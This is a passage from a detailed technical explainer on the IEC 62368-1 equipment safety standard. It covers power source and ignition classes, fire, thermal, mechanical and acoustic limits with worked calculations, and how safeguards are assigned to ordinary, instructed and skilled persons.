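
The time windows allow brief surges, such as the current that charges a product's capacitors when someone switches it on. PS2 has no limit for the first 5 seconds.

Ecma International's 2002 standard set a stricter limit for the first few seconds. A PS1 source could deliver 100 watts for 1 second and 15 watts after that, or at most 130 joules in the first 3 seconds. The later limit allows 1,500 joules in the same time. If all the heat stayed in one gram of plastic, 130 joules would warm it by roughly 100 °C, while 1,500 joules could heat it well past its ignition temperature. The later limit is therefore safe only if the heat escapes or spreads through more material.

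Neither Ecma's standard nor the UL briefs explain the change. The most likely reason is that protective circuits need time to react. The third edition's rule for hot components excluded the first 3 seconds after a fault if the circuit used electronic protection, a regulator or a PTC device (a resistor that reduces the current as it heats up). With Ecma's 1-second window, some circuits with slower protection would not have qualified as PS1, even though their power soon fell to a few watts.

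The third edition's written definition of PS1 requires only that the power not exceed 15 watts after 3 seconds. Read literally, it sets no limit for the first 3 seconds, so a cautious designer would still observe the older 500-watt limit.

### What the 2023 edition changed for PS2

UL Solutions' comparison of the third and fourth editions lists no change to the wattages or time windows. The fourth edition did change how manufacturers may use older test results to show that a circuit is PS2.

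The old computing standard had a category for circuits with restricted output, called limited power sources (LPS). Ecma defined PS2 by the LPS limits. The IEC standard gave PS2 its own limit of 100 watts, but until 2023 it let circuits that met the LPS requirements count as PS2 when a designer was controlling the spread of fire. The fourth edition removed that allowance and added a statement that circuits which "have previously been evaluated" as LPS count as no higher than PS2.

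UL Solutions takes this to mean that little changes for a cable between two products. Inside a product, however, it expects manufacturers to test old LPS circuits against the PS2 limit. The few that fail will be PS3, and the product may then need a fire enclosure that it did not need before. The new statement, as UL quotes it, does not distinguish between circuits inside and outside the product, so another certifier could reasonably read it more leniently.

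### Measuring the power a source can deliver

The class depends on the power that a source could deliver if something went wrong, which may be much more than the product normally uses. The tester looks first for the worst fault in the load, meaning the circuit that receives the power, and then for the worst fault in the source:

1. Connect a wattmeter at the point where the source feeds the circuit, and a variable resistor in place of the normal load.
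2. Start with the resistor at its highest value and quickly adjust it until the source delivers the most power it can.
3. Compare the power after 3 and 5 seconds with the limits.
4. If a fuse blows, repeat the measurement at 125% of the fuse's rated current. If an electronic limiter cuts in, repeat it just below the current at which that happened.
5. Reconnect the normal load. Short-circuit or disconnect the relevant components of the source one at a time, and measure the power again after each fault.
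6. Classify the circuit by the highest result from either part of the test.

The fourth step matters because a fuse can carry slightly more than its rated current for a long time. Suppose a 12-volt supply with very little internal resistance has a 5-ampere fuse. At 125% of the fuse's rating, the supply delivers 6.25 amperes, or 75 watts, and is PS2. With an 8-ampere fuse, it would deliver 10 amperes, or 120 watts, and be PS3.

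#### The maximum-power calculation

For a simple source, the result of the second step can be calculated. Treat the source as a fixed voltage V behind an internal resistance R. If the load has resistance L, the current is V/(R + L), and the power in the load is

P = V²L / (R + L)²

A large load resistance lets little current through. A very small one draws a large current, but most of the voltage is then lost inside the source. The power is greatest when L equals R, which gives

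P = V²/4R

A 12-volt source with an internal resistance of 1 ohm can deliver at most 144/4, or 36 watts, and is PS2. A 5-volt source with an internal resistance of 0.5 ohm can deliver at most 25/2, or 12.5 watts, and is PS1.

| Load on the 12-volt source | Current | Power in the load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ohms (a perfect short circuit) | 12 A | 0 W |
| 0.25 ohms | 9.6 A | 23 W |
| 1 ohm | 6 A | 36 W |
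| 4 ohms | 2.4 A | 23 W |
| 11 ohms | 1 A | 11 W |

A product that normally behaves like the 11-ohm load uses only 11 watts, but its supply is still PS2. The table also shows why the tester uses a variable resistor. A perfect short circuit puts no heat into the load, while a partial one, such as a damaged component that still has some resistance, can receive the full 36 watts.

The standard requires a measurement because the formula doesn't work for most modern power supplies, whose electronics hold the voltage steady and then cut the current at a set limit. For a 12-volt supply with an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms, the formula gives 720 watts, but a 3-ampere limiter would keep the actual power to about 36 watts.

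#### Faults in the source

A fault in the source can change the class. Suppose the 5-volt source normally feeds a 5-ohm load, and its regulator fails so that the voltage rises to 12 volts. The current is then 12/5.5, or about 2.2 amperes, and the load receives about 24 watts, which makes the circuit PS2, although the test with the variable resistor put it in PS1. Nezu and Sato warn about this and advise paying special attention to the components that control voltage or current near the boundary between two classes.

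The tester simulates faults in the source with a normal load, and uses the variable resistor to simulate a failed load only when the source is intact. The same source could deliver 72 watts if the regulator failed while the load had the worst possible resistance, but the standard's general assumption of a single fault excludes that case.

A designer can also lower the class partway along a circuit. If a 2-ohm resistor follows the 12-volt source, the total resistance ahead of the load is 3 ohms, and the most power available beyond the resistor is 144/12, or 12 watts. If the resistor fails as a short circuit, the normal 11-ohm load receives only 11 watts. Everything beyond the resistor is therefore PS1, but the resistor itself is not. If the circuit beyond it shorts, 4 amperes flow through the resistor and it dissipates 32 watts, so it may get very hot.

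### Potential ignition sources

The PS class describes a whole circuit, but a fire starts at a particular place. The standard defines two kinds of places where a fire could start, called potential ignition sources (PIS).

An arcing PIS is a place where current could jump a gap. Bull (2010), in *Potential Ignition Sources (PIS)*, another UL brief, writes that the cause is generally a loose connection, such as a cracked solder joint, a weak connector contact or a screw that nobody tightened enough. Both of these conditions must hold:

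- The voltage across the open gap, measured after 3 seconds, exceeds 50 volts (peak or d.c.).
- The peak voltage multiplied by the r.m.s. current exceeds 15.

The second figure is the voltage when the gap is open multiplied by the current in normal operation. These don't occur at the same moment, and Bull points out that nobody measures the figure directly, even though it looks like a power in watts.

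A 230-volt supply peaks at about 325 volts, so any current above 46 mA meets the second condition, and almost every mains connection is a candidate. A connection at a steady 48 volts never qualifies, even if it carries hundreds of watts.

The standard exempts connections that are unlikely to open or that have a parallel connection able to carry the full power. It suggests that a crimp made by a machine or a proper tool could count as reliable. Ecma's 2002 standard was stricter for mains circuits, where it required a second crimp in parallel or solder on top of the first.

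A resistive PIS is a part heated by the current flowing through it. The fourth edition defines it as any part of a PS2 or PS3 circuit that dissipates more than 15 watts for longer than 30 seconds in normal or abnormal operation, or after a single fault. The 2-ohm resistor in the earlier example meets this definition because a short circuit beyond it could leave it dissipating 32 watts.

For some circuits, the third edition had an extra test that also classed a part as a potential ignition source if it dissipated more than 100 watts between 3 and 30 seconds after a fault. According to UL Solutions, the committee dropped this test to make the measurement more practical "without compromising safety". The new rule is more lenient, however. On Bull's reading of the older test, a regulated part that drew 200 watts for 20 seconds after a fault was a potential ignition source. Under the new rule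 it is not, although it would release 4,000 joules.

#### Why PS1 circuits have none

The standard recognises no potential ignition source, arcing or resistive, in a PS1 circuit. For resistive sources, this follows from the definitions. A PS1 power source can't supply more than 15 watts after 3 seconds, so no part can dissipate more than 15 watts for 30 seconds.

The voltage and current criteria for an arcing PIS do not by themselves exclude PS1 circuits. A 100-volt source with an internal resistance of 200 ohms can deliver at most 12.5 watts, which makes it PS1. If it normally feeds a 200-ohm load, the current is 0.25 amperes. The open-circuit voltage is above 50 volts, and the product of voltage and current is 25, so a loose connection would meet both conditions for an arcing PIS. The standard still excludes PS1 circuits "because of the limits of the power source".

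That exclusion is based on a judgement about ordinary electronics. A small soldering iron reaches several hundred degrees on about 15 watts because it concentrates the heat in a narrow tip. In most circuits, the heat from 15 watts spreads into the board, the metal parts and the air, so the committee's assumption is reasonable for them. It also fits the description of class 1, in which ignition is unlikely but not impossible.

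### Two strategies against fire

During normal and abnormal operation of any product, nothing may ignite, and no part may get hotter than 90% of its material's spontaneous ignition temperature in degrees Celsius. If that temperature is unknown, the limit is 300 °C.

For single faults, the designer chooses between reducing the likelihood of ignition and controlling the spread of fire. Different parts of one product may use different strategies. The third edition's main demands are as follows:

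| Class | Reducing the likelihood of ignition | Controlling the spread of fire |
|---|---|---|
| PS1 | Nothing further | Nothing further |
| PS2 | Separation from ignition sources, approved components and fault tests | Flame-resistant boards, wiring and components, but no fire enclosure |
| PS3 | The same as for PS2, up to 4,000 W | The PS2 measures, flame-resistant connectors and a fire enclosure |

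Many of these requirements use flammability ratings. In the usual test, a laboratory holds a small flame under a vertical strip of plastic and then removes it. A V-0 material stops burning within 10 seconds. V-1 and V-2 materials may take up to 30 seconds, and V-2 materials may also drip while burning. HB materials only have to burn slowly when held horizontally.

#### Reducing the likelihood of ignition

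Under this strategy, a single fault must not lead to sustained flames. The strategy can be used only for circuits that can draw no more than 4,000 watts continuously. Products with an ordinary household plug automatically count as below this limit. For equipment with an industrial plug or a permanent connection, the designer multiplies the mains voltage by the rating of the building's fuse or circuit breaker. At 230 volts, a 16-ampere breaker gives 3,680 watts, which is acceptable, but a 20-ampere breaker gives 4,600 watts, which is over the limit.

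The designer has to find each potential ignition source and keep combustible material out of the region that a flame there could reach. The product's outer surface is treated as if something combustible, such as a newspaper or curtain, were lying on it. If there isn't enough room for this separation, the designer can use a fire barrier made of metal or V-1 plastic, or make the nearby material V-1. Parts smaller than 1,750 cubic millimetres (about a 12 mm cube) or with less than 4 grams of combustible material may stay within that region.

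Motors, transformers and mains components must meet their own standards. The tester then introduces the relevant faults one at a time and watches the temperatures until they settle. If a track on the circuit board burns through and stops the current, the tester bridges the gap and continues, so that a design can't pass just because the track happened to fail. If it is unclear what a fault will do, the tester repeats it twice with new components.

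Fire protection can require a fault test that shock protection does not. UL Solutions' *IEC 62368-1 Knowledge HUB FAQ* discusses a power-supply chip in which basic insulation separates the control circuit from the power transistor. UL sees no need to test a short circuit between the two for shock, because the standard doesn't require safety insulation there. It does consider the test appropriate for fire, since the insulation is a single safeguard and its failure could start a fire.

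#### Controlling the spread of fire

The other strategy accepts that something may ignite and limits what can burn next. It is available at any power level.

In a PS2 circuit, printed boards need a rating of at least V-1, and the wiring needs flame-resistant insulation. Most other components can comply in any of several ways, such as being made of V-2 material, sitting on V-1 material, being very small, or passing a test that shows they don't ignite after a fault.

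A PS3 circuit needs all of this and a fire enclosure, which may be the product's outer case or a box inside it. Connectors and other parts that may arc generally need V-1 material. The enclosure must be made of metal, another non-combustible material or V-1 plastic. Above 4,000 watts, the plastic must pass a more severe flame test. The IEC rule is more lenient than Ecma's 2002 standard, which required V-0 for every plastic fire enclosure.

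A plastic enclosure within 13 mm of an arcing PIS or 5 mm of a resistive one normally still has to meet the stricter V-0 rating. Ecma used the same two distances. Bull attributes the difference to how the heat travels, since an arc radiates heat across the air while a hot part or its flame can heat plastic directly.

A fire enclosure also needs ventilation openings, but flames or burning drops can escape through them. The second edition limited openings directly above an ignition source to 5 mm in any direction, or to slots of any length up to 1 mm wide. Larger openings had to pass a flame test. The limits for openings underneath depended partly on which materials might drip through them.

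The fourth edition simplified this strategy by largely separating it from the identification of ignition sources. In that edition, ordinary components in a PS2 circuit no longer count as resistive ignition sources, while every component that carries current in a PS3 circuit is treated as a resistive ignition source without a test. Ignition sources still affect the requirements for the enclosure's material and openings.

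#### Choosing between them

For a product with only PS2 circuits, controlling the spread of fire is often simpler than reducing the likelihood of ignition. The 12-volt source with its 2-ohm resistor then needs a V-1 board and suitable components, but no fire enclosure. To reduce the likelihood of ignition, the designer would have to keep combustible material away from the resistor or put a barrier around it, and then test the circuit under fault conditions. UL Solutions gives similar advice for d.c.-powered products that contain only resistive ignition sources. A rechargeable lithium battery complicates the choice because it usually needs its own fire enclosure.

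For a PS3 circuit below 4,000 watts, the decision is less obvious. Reducing the likelihood of ignition can avoid the cost of a fire enclosure and the poorer cooling that comes with it, but the manufacturer must then find the faults that could start a fire and show that none leads to sustained flames.

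## Heat, moving parts, light and sound, and the hazards that have no class

A surface can burn skin at a temperature far too low to start a fire. The standard therefore has separate thermal classes, TS1 to TS3, for parts that people can touch. The class depends on the surface's temperature, its material and how long someone is likely to touch it.

*Touch Temperature Limits* (Chiang, 2010), a UL brief on the first edition, gives the TS1 limits below. The committee based them on ISO 13732-1, an ergonomics standard for hot surfaces. Each TS2 limit is 10 °C higher, and anything hotter is TS3. The fuser in a laser printer, which melts toner onto the paper, is a typical TS3 part.

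| Length of contact | Example | Metal, TS1 / TS2 | Plastic, TS1 / TS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Touching a hot surface by accident | 70 / 80 °C | 94 / 104 °C |
| 1 to 10 seconds | Pressing a button | 60 / 70 °C | 77 / 87 °C |
| 10 seconds to 1 minute | Adjusting a volume knob | 51 / 61 °C | 60 / 70 °C |
| Over 1 minute | Holding a handle | 48 / 58 °C | 48 / 58 °C |

Robinson's 2023 table has the same TS1 values for metal at both ends of the range, and UL Solutions reports no intended technical change to the thermal classes in the fourth edition.

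Plastic has higher temperature limits than metal for short contact because heat moves through it slowly. The layer against the skin cools, and little heat arrives from deeper inside to replace what was lost. After a minute, that heat has had time to arrive, and the limits for the two materials are the same. Designers face a conflict because the metals that are best at carrying heat out of a product are also the ones that transfer it fastest to a hand.

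The class of a hot part depends on an estimate of contact time. A metal part at 65 °C is TS1 if people touch it for less than a second, TS2 if they press it for five seconds and TS3 if they hold it for thirty. The first edition left this estimate to the manufacturer, which has an incentive to choose a short time. Chiang expected the rule to cause some difficulty at certification.

The first edition was also fairly lenient about overheating in abnormal operation. A TS1 metal part could reach 80 °C if the user could not tell that something was wrong, and it had no temperature limit if the malfunction was evident. This relied on the user to respond sensibly, which is a weak assumption for a product within reach of a small child. The fourth edition is stricter about wearable devices, which touch the skin all day. According to UL Solutions, their TS1 parts must stay within the TS1 limits even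 after a single fault.

### The aluminium block and the aluminium foil

Temperature is only a proxy for the heat that reaches the skin. In *Risk assessment versus HBSE*, an email to other safety engineers, Nute (2022) points out that temperature and contact time cannot distinguish an aluminium block from aluminium foil. Both are metal, so the table puts them in the same class at the same temperature.

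Suppose both are at 80 °C and a fingertip touches one square centimetre of each. The heat available from the metal directly under the finger is its mass times its specific heat (0.9 joules per gram per degree) times the drop in temperature. For a drop to 35 °C, roughly the temperature of skin, the figures are:

| | Thickness | Mass under the finger | Heat available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 10 mm | 2.7 g | 109 J |
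| Kitchen foil | 0.016 mm | 0.0043 g | 0.17 J |

The heat in the foil would warm the top millimetre of skin by about half a degree. Some more heat flows in from the foil around the finger, but it is too thin to carry much. The block can keep the skin close to 80 °C for as long as the finger stays there.

Nute concludes that injury depends on energy per unit of time. He compares a car that brakes with one that crashes. The passengers lose the same kinetic energy in both cases, but only the crash removes it fast enough to injure them. Nute's conclusion fits the car example better than the foil example. At first, the foil heats the skin about as fast as the block does, because both are aluminium at 80 °C, but the foil runs out of heat within a few thousandths of a second. A better measure would include both the rate of transfer and its duration, much as the shock limits depend on current and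 duration.

The temperature limit in this example is conservative, which can still be a problem for manufacturers of wireless phone chargers, because the chargers can heat metal objects left on them. The fourth edition gives each test object its own limit: 85 °C for a steel disc, 120 °C for an aluminium ring and 155 °C for aluminium foil. UL Solutions writes that additional research supported these higher values.

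The European version has a more general remedy. It allows a part that is likely to cool when touched to be assessed under IEC's *Guide 117* (2010), which charts burn thresholds separately for bare metal, coated metal, and ceramics, glass and stone.

### Moving parts, sharp edges and falling equipment

The mechanical classes, MS1 to MS3, define injury by whether it needs medical care. According to the third edition, an MS2 source may cause pain, but nobody should need a doctor or a hospital. An MS3 source may make either necessary. The standard sets numerical limits for only a few kinds of source.

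#### Fan blades

For fans, the class depends on the rotational speed N, in revolutions per minute, and a factor K:

K = 6 × 10⁻⁷ × m r² N²

Here m is the mass of the moving part in kilograms, and r is the distance from the centre of the shaft to the blade tip in millimetres. A fan is MS1 if

N/15,000 + K/2,400 ≤ 1

If it fails that test, it is MS2 if it meets the condition for its material:

- Plastic blades: N/44,000 + K/7,200 ≤ 1
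- Other blades: N/22,000 + K/3,600 ≤ 1

Anything above these limits is MS3.

K measures kinetic energy. After unit conversion, it is about 109 times the energy in joules that the moving part would have if all its mass travelled at the speed of the blade tips. The separate term for speed is presumably there because a faster fan strikes a finger more often before the person pulls away. The MS2 constants for plastic are exactly twice those for other materials, which is consistent with plastic blades bending more easily.

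The table applies the formula to an imaginary computer fan with a 60 mm radius and a moving mass of 100 grams.

| Speed | K | Result of the MS1 formula | Class with plastic blades | Class with metal blades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 rpm | 864 | 0.49 | MS1 | MS1 |
| 3,000 rpm | 1,944 | 1.01 | MS2 | MS2 |
| 4,000 rpm | 3,456 | 1.71 | MS2 | MS3 |
| 6,000 rpm | 7,776 | 3.64 | MS3 | MS3 |

The relevant speed is the fan's speed in the finished product, which may run the fan at a different voltage from the one on the fan's label.

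#### Where judgement replaces measurement

Engineers must classify gears, hinges, sharp corners and most other mechanical sources using only the descriptions of the classes. The third edition explains that a moving part's shape and elasticity, as well as its kinetic energy, affect whether it injures someone, so the classification "can only be based on typical experience and engineering judgement".

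This limits one of the main claims for hazard-based engineering. Nute prefers it to risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, because he finds it repeatable and not subjective. Voltage measurements fit that description, but two competent engineers could put the same hinge in different classes. Doug Nix, a machinery safety consultant, similarly argued in the same exchange that when data on a hazard are missing, the user has to estimate and brings in the same biases. Nute agreed that some of the data are hard to find.

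The committee assigned the class in advance in a few cases. The cutters of a paper shredder, for example, are always MS3. The tester pushes a wedge-shaped probe into the feed slot with a force of up to 45 newtons for a strip-cut shredder and 90 newtons for a cross-cut one, and the probe must not touch any moving part.

#### Equipment that can tip or fall

The stability class depends on mass. Equipment up to 7 kg is MS1 and needs no stability test, equipment up to 25 kg is MS2, and anything heavier is MS3. A typical test for the heavier classes tilts the product by 10° in every direction to see whether it falls over.

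Mass is a poor guide to injury, however, because the energy of a fall also depends on height. The third edition requires every television over 7 kg to come with a warning that it may fall and cause "serious personal injury or death", yet a 15 kg television is only MS2. The mass limits therefore mainly determine which tests a product needs.

Equipment on walls and ceilings has separate limits, based on height and mass. Anything that may be mounted more than 2 metres up is MS3. Below that, equipment is MS1 up to 1 kg and MS2 if it is heavier. Oddly, this makes a 200-gram sensor at 2.5 metres MS3, although it would reach the floor with only about 5 joules, while a 15 kg television at 1.5 metres is MS2 and would land with about 220 joules. The rule makes more sense if the committee was thinking of objects falling on someone's head, but it is still rough.

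### Lasers, lamps and X-rays

The radiation classes, RS1 to RS3, cover lasers, lamps, X-rays and sound. For light, the committee relied on two existing standards. IEC 60825-1 sorts lasers into classes numbered from 1, which is safe in normal use, to 4, which can burn skin and start fires. IEC 62471 sorts lamps and LEDs into an exempt group and three risk groups. Both account for exposure time and wavelength. Wavelength matters because the eye focuses visible light onto the retina but absorbs most ultraviolet light nearer the front.

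A borrowed class differs slightly in meaning from an electrical one. The electrical class ignores any enclosure, but the laser standard classifies a product by the light that can get out. A disc drive may contain a laser strong enough to damage an eye and still be a Class 1 laser product, because its case keeps the beam inside. The laser class therefore includes the effect of a safeguard, so an engineer who opens the case for repair cannot rely on that class.

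X-rays were mainly a concern with the high voltages in old picture tubes. The RS1 limit is a dose rate of about 5 microsieverts per hour, measured 5 cm from the product's surface.

### Sound from personal music players

Loud music can damage hearing without causing pain, and the damage builds up over years. The simpler of the standard's two methods limits the sound level. A music player sold with its own earphones is RS1 if it produces up to 85 dB(A) while playing a standard test noise, and RS2 if it produces more than that, up to 100 dB(A). The unit dB(A) is the decibel adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. If people can plug in any earphones, the tester measures the output voltage instead.

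The other method counts exposure over a rolling week. The weekly allowance is the sound energy of 40 hours at 80 dB(A), and the player keeps an estimate of how much of it the listener has used. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the energy, so for t hours at a level of L decibels,

dose = 100% × (t/40) × 10^((L − 80)/10)

| Level | Time that uses up the weekly allowance |
|---|---|
| 80 dB(A) | 40 hours |
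| 85 dB(A) | 12.6 hours |
| 90 dB(A) | 4 hours |
| 95 dB(A) | 76 minutes |
| 100 dB(A) | 24 minutes |

When the dose reaches 100%, the player has to warn the listener, and it must turn the volume down if the listener does not acknowledge the warning.

The two methods can give different results. Someone who listens at 85 dB(A) for three hours a day uses 166% of the allowance, even though a player limited to that level is RS1, the class that needs no safeguard. Someone who listens at 95 dB(A) for ten minutes a day uses only 92%. The dose is the better measure because it tracks the energy that reaches the ear, whereas the temperature limits do not track the energy transferred from the foil. Measuring dose is practical here because a music player can track its own output, though its count leaves out sound from concerts, noisy workplaces and other devices.

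The International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization adopted the same weekly allowance for adults in guidelines first approved in 2018, and set a lower level of 75 dB(A) for children.

### Hazards without a class

Nute traces hazard-based engineering to James J. Gibson, a researcher at Cornell University who studied how children are injured in car accidents. Gibson held that only an exchange of energy can injure a living thing, and he listed five forms: mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical and electrical. IEC 62368-1 has classes for all of these forms except chemical energy.

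#### Hazardous substances

The standard ranks the safeguards against hazardous substances instead of assigning the substances to classes. The designer should first enclose the substance in a container that is strong enough and will not be degraded by its contents over the product's lifetime. Where containment is impractical, the instructions must specify protective equipment, such as gloves. A substance that can injure someone also needs a warning. The third edition leaves the classification of other substances to chemical legislation.

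A hazard can lack a class even when a numerical limit for it exists. One example is ozone, a gas that some printers and copiers produce. The third edition cites a typical long-term exposure limit of 0.1 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, but the tester only checks that the instructions mention the ozone precaution and does not measure the gas. This is probably because the concentration depends on the size and ventilation of the room, which the manufacturer does not control.

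#### Coin cells

Coin cells are the small round batteries in remote controls and kitchen scales. A typical one is harmless by the measures of voltage and power, because it supplies 3 volts, far below the 60-volt ES1 limit, and much less than the 15 watts allowed for PS1.

If a child swallows a coin or button cell, it can lodge in the gullet. The current through the moist tissue then produces a strong alkali, which can cause severe burns within about two hours. The ES1 voltage limits assume contact through dry skin, so they do not apply inside the body.

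The standard deals with this by requiring a warning, setting rules for the battery compartment and testing its strength. UL Solutions explains that the construction rules depend on whether opening the compartment takes a tool, such as a screwdriver or a coin. Computers and servers with a cell deep inside are exempt from these rules but still need the warning. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission found that the 2023 edition does not meet Reese's Law, the American law on these batteries, and accepted UL 4200A instead.

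#### Lithium batteries

A fully charged phone battery supplies about 4 volts, which makes it ES1, but it may store more than 50,000 joules. If it is damaged or overcharged, it can go into thermal runaway, in which heat speeds up chemical reactions that release more heat. The flammable liquid in the battery can then burn too, releasing energy in addition to the stored electrical energy.

The fourth edition covers these batteries in an annex with requirements for charging, a fire enclosure and a drop test. The charging rules matter because a charger can start the runaway by supplying too much voltage or by charging a cell that is too hot or too cold. The drop test addresses mechanical damage, which is another cause.

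The power classes still help decide which batteries can be exempt. UL Solutions reports that cells within PS1 do not need the fire enclosure, and that rechargeable lithium coin cells with an internal resistance above 3 ohms are exempt from the annex's additional safeguards for lithium batteries. The coin cells are exempt because their resistance limits their power. The maximum is V²/4R, or about 1.5 watts at 4.2 volts and 3 ohms. A phone battery with an internal resistance of 0.05 ohms could deliver about 88 watts without its protective circuit, which would make it PS2.

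#### What these cases have in common

In all three cases, the energy a tester can measure at the outside of the product is a poor guide to the harm, because the harm comes from a chemical reaction. Whether that reaction happens depends on where the substance ends up or what happens to the battery. A coin cell that is harmless in the hand becomes dangerous in the gullet, although its voltage is the same.

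The three-block model still fits hazards that have no class, since each has a source, a route and a body part or fuel. The committee assumes that the source is dangerous, without comparing it with a threshold, and writes requirements for whatever contains or controls it. This is similar to declaring an electrical source to be class 3.

This works, but it gives up some of the method's advantages. A designer can make a hot surface safe by cooling it to TS1, but a coin cell's voltage is already within the electrical class 1 limit, so lowering it achieves nothing. A threshold also helps a committee decide how much protection is enough. Without one, the committee has to decide how strong a battery door should be based on accidents and what children can do with their hands, which is much closer to the incident-based approach that hazard-based engineering was meant to replace.

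## Safeguards: how many are required, for whom, and what counts as one

A safeguard is a part, system or instruction intended specifically to reduce the likelihood of pain, injury or fire. The number a product needs depends on the class of each energy source and on who might be exposed to it. A repair engineer can recognise a live terminal inside a printer and avoid it, but someone who opens the same cover to clear a paper jam may not know it is there.

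### Ordinary, instructed and skilled persons

An **ordinary person** is anyone without relevant training. In the introduction to the fourth edition, the IEC includes people who have access to the equipment or are near it, so a visiting child counts as well as the owner. The requirements for ordinary persons apply unless the standard states otherwise.

An **instructed person** is someone a skilled person has trained or is supervising so that they can identify energy sources that can cause pain and avoid touching them by accident. An office employee who has learned to replace a part inside a large photocopier might qualify.

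A **skilled person** has training or experience in the equipment's technology and can recognise energy sources that may cause pain or injury. Service engineers are the usual example.

National law can narrow these categories. In Germany, a person counts as instructed or skilled only after meeting certain legal requirements, and Australia may require a licence for the work. A warning label does not turn an ordinary person into an instructed one, so a manufacturer cannot use a label to justify providing less insulation.

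### Basic, supplementary and reinforced safeguards

A **basic safeguard** works while the equipment is operating normally or abnormally. A **supplementary safeguard** protects people if the basic one fails, and the two together form a double safeguard. A **reinforced safeguard** is a single safeguard that the standard treats as equal to both. The IEC gives these examples:

| Where the safeguard is | Basic | Supplementary | Reinforced |
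|---|---|---|---|
| In the product, against shock | Basic insulation | Supplementary insulation | Reinforced insulation |
| In the product, against fire | Normal temperatures below the ignition point | Fire enclosure | None |
| In the building | Wire of the right size | Fuse or circuit breaker | Socket outlet |
| On the person | Gloves | Insulating floor mat | Insulated gloves for live conductors |

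A double safeguard combines two safeguards that are unlikely to fail together, while a reinforced safeguard is a single one that is very unlikely to fail. Under the standard, reinforced insulation must keep working when something else in the equipment breaks, but testers do not simulate the failure of the insulation itself, even though that would leave nothing between the person and the energy source.

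Under the 2002 standard from Ecma International, an ordinary person may touch the basic safeguard around a class 2 electrical source, but only the supplementary safeguard around a class 3 source. For example, the thin insulation on a mains wire inside a product is a basic safeguard, so the case has to keep fingers away from it. Otherwise a crack in the insulation would be enough to injure someone.

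### How many safeguards each person needs

Ecma's standard gives the required number of safeguards against electric shock:

| Energy source | Ordinary | Instructed | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Class 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary person needs enough safeguards that a single fault could expose them to pain but not to injury. One is enough for a class 2 source, which can cause pain but is unlikely to injure them if the safeguard fails. A class 3 source can injure them, so they need a second safeguard in case the first fails.

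The IEC standard covers every form of energy and names the kind of safeguard instead of giving a number. Nute and Ivans (2014), in *Developing Safety Requirements and Designing Safe Products*, both set out its rules:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person | None | Basic | Basic and supplementary, or reinforced |
| Instructed person | None | Precautionary | Basic and supplementary, or reinforced |
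| Skilled person | None | Skill | Skill |

A precautionary safeguard is the training or supervision that leads an instructed person to take care. A skill safeguard is a skilled person's own education and experience. Both apply mainly during servicing, when someone may have to remove a cover or defeat another equipment safeguard to do the work.

For class 2 sources, the two standards differ mostly in description. Neither requires a physical barrier between the source and an instructed person, but Ecma counts this as no safeguard, while the IEC counts the person's caution as one. The IEC doesn't prescribe what the training must contain, and assumes that it works wherever the standard uses the term "instructed person". Unlike with insulation, a laboratory can't test the caution of an employee whom the manufacturer has never met.

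The difference is larger for a skilled person near a class 3 source. Ecma required the designer to position or guard bare ES3 parts so that an engineer working on something else was unlikely to touch them. The IEC relies on skill, but adds an equipment safeguard where a startled engineer might hit a class 3 source that is out of sight. Skill does little to prevent involuntary movements. The commentary published by BSI explains that an engineer concentrating on one dangerous part may flinch and touch another, or bump into it in a cramped space.

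Ecma also required one safeguard between ES1 and ES2 circuits, and two between ES3 and either of the lower classes. ES3 and ES2 circuits need two between them, even though a person already has one safeguard against the ES2 circuit, because the failure of a single layer of insulation would put ES3 energy on the ES2 side. A source that can exceed the class 2 limits after one fault is class 3 by definition, so with only one safeguard the lower circuit would itself be ES3.

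### The order of preference

ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks the ways of reducing risk. BSI's commentary shows how the six steps in IEC 62368-1 correspond to it:

| Guide 51 | IEC 62368-1 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | 1. Limit all energy to class 1 | A fan too slow and light to hurt a finger |
| Guards and protective devices | 2. Equipment safeguards | A grille over a faster fan |
| | 3. Installation safeguards | Bolts that fix a tall cabinet to the floor |
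| | 4. Personal safeguards | Gloves |
| Information for end users | 5. Behavioural safeguards | An engineer's training |
| | 6. Instructional safeguards | A label that warns of a hot surface |

Inherently safe design comes first because it is likely to keep working. A slow fan remains harmless even if someone loses the grille. But a product often needs energy above class 1 to work. A laser printer, for example, needs a part hot enough to burn someone in order to melt toner.

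Equipment safeguards rank above those in the building or on the person because they protect everyone, including people who know nothing about the hazard, and because the manufacturer controls them. The manufacturer does not control the building's wiring. The standard sets no requirements for that wiring but assumes that protective earthing is present and works. Protective earthing is partly in the product and partly in the building, so a metal case designed to be earthed loses its supplementary safeguard in a house without a working earth.

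The bottom of the ranking is less clear. BSI's commentary puts behavioural safeguards above instructional ones, but the IEC's introduction treats an instructional safeguard as a type of behavioural safeguard. The committee probably means that trained people are more reliable than untrained people reading a label.

#### Why warnings come last

A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and acts on it every time, because it doesn't change or block the energy. In *Models for Protection Against Injury*, a 1996 column from In Compliance Magazine, Nute points out that a warning relies on people either to avoid a hazard or to use protection of their own. The manufacturer can't make them do either, so Nute calls a warning "a poor substitute for an equipment safeguard".

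Ivans, an engineer at UL, gives a worked example that puts rough numbers on this. Lightning can send a surge down a telephone line and injure someone who is using the phone. He puts the chance of a strike on the line at 1 in 10 and the chance that someone is on the phone at that moment at 1 in 100. The risk without protection is therefore 1 in 1,000 over the product's lifetime. He then adds two safeguards:

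| Protection | Chance of injury |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| A surge protector that fails 1 time in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The same protector and a warning not to use the phone in a storm | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The protector reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000 and the warning by a factor of 10. Ivans chose round figures for teaching, so they are not evidence of how well warnings work in practice. He first put the protector's failure rate at 1 in 100,000, then raised it to 1 in 10,000 because some of the surge still gets through, and finally to 1 in 1,000 because an installer might fit the protector badly. Even at that rate, the protector is far more effective than the warning.

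The standard allows a warning to replace an equipment safeguard when the equipment could not otherwise work. The IEC's examples are hot parts in an office photocopier and the cutter on a commercial printer that uses continuous rolls of paper.

### What counts as a safeguard

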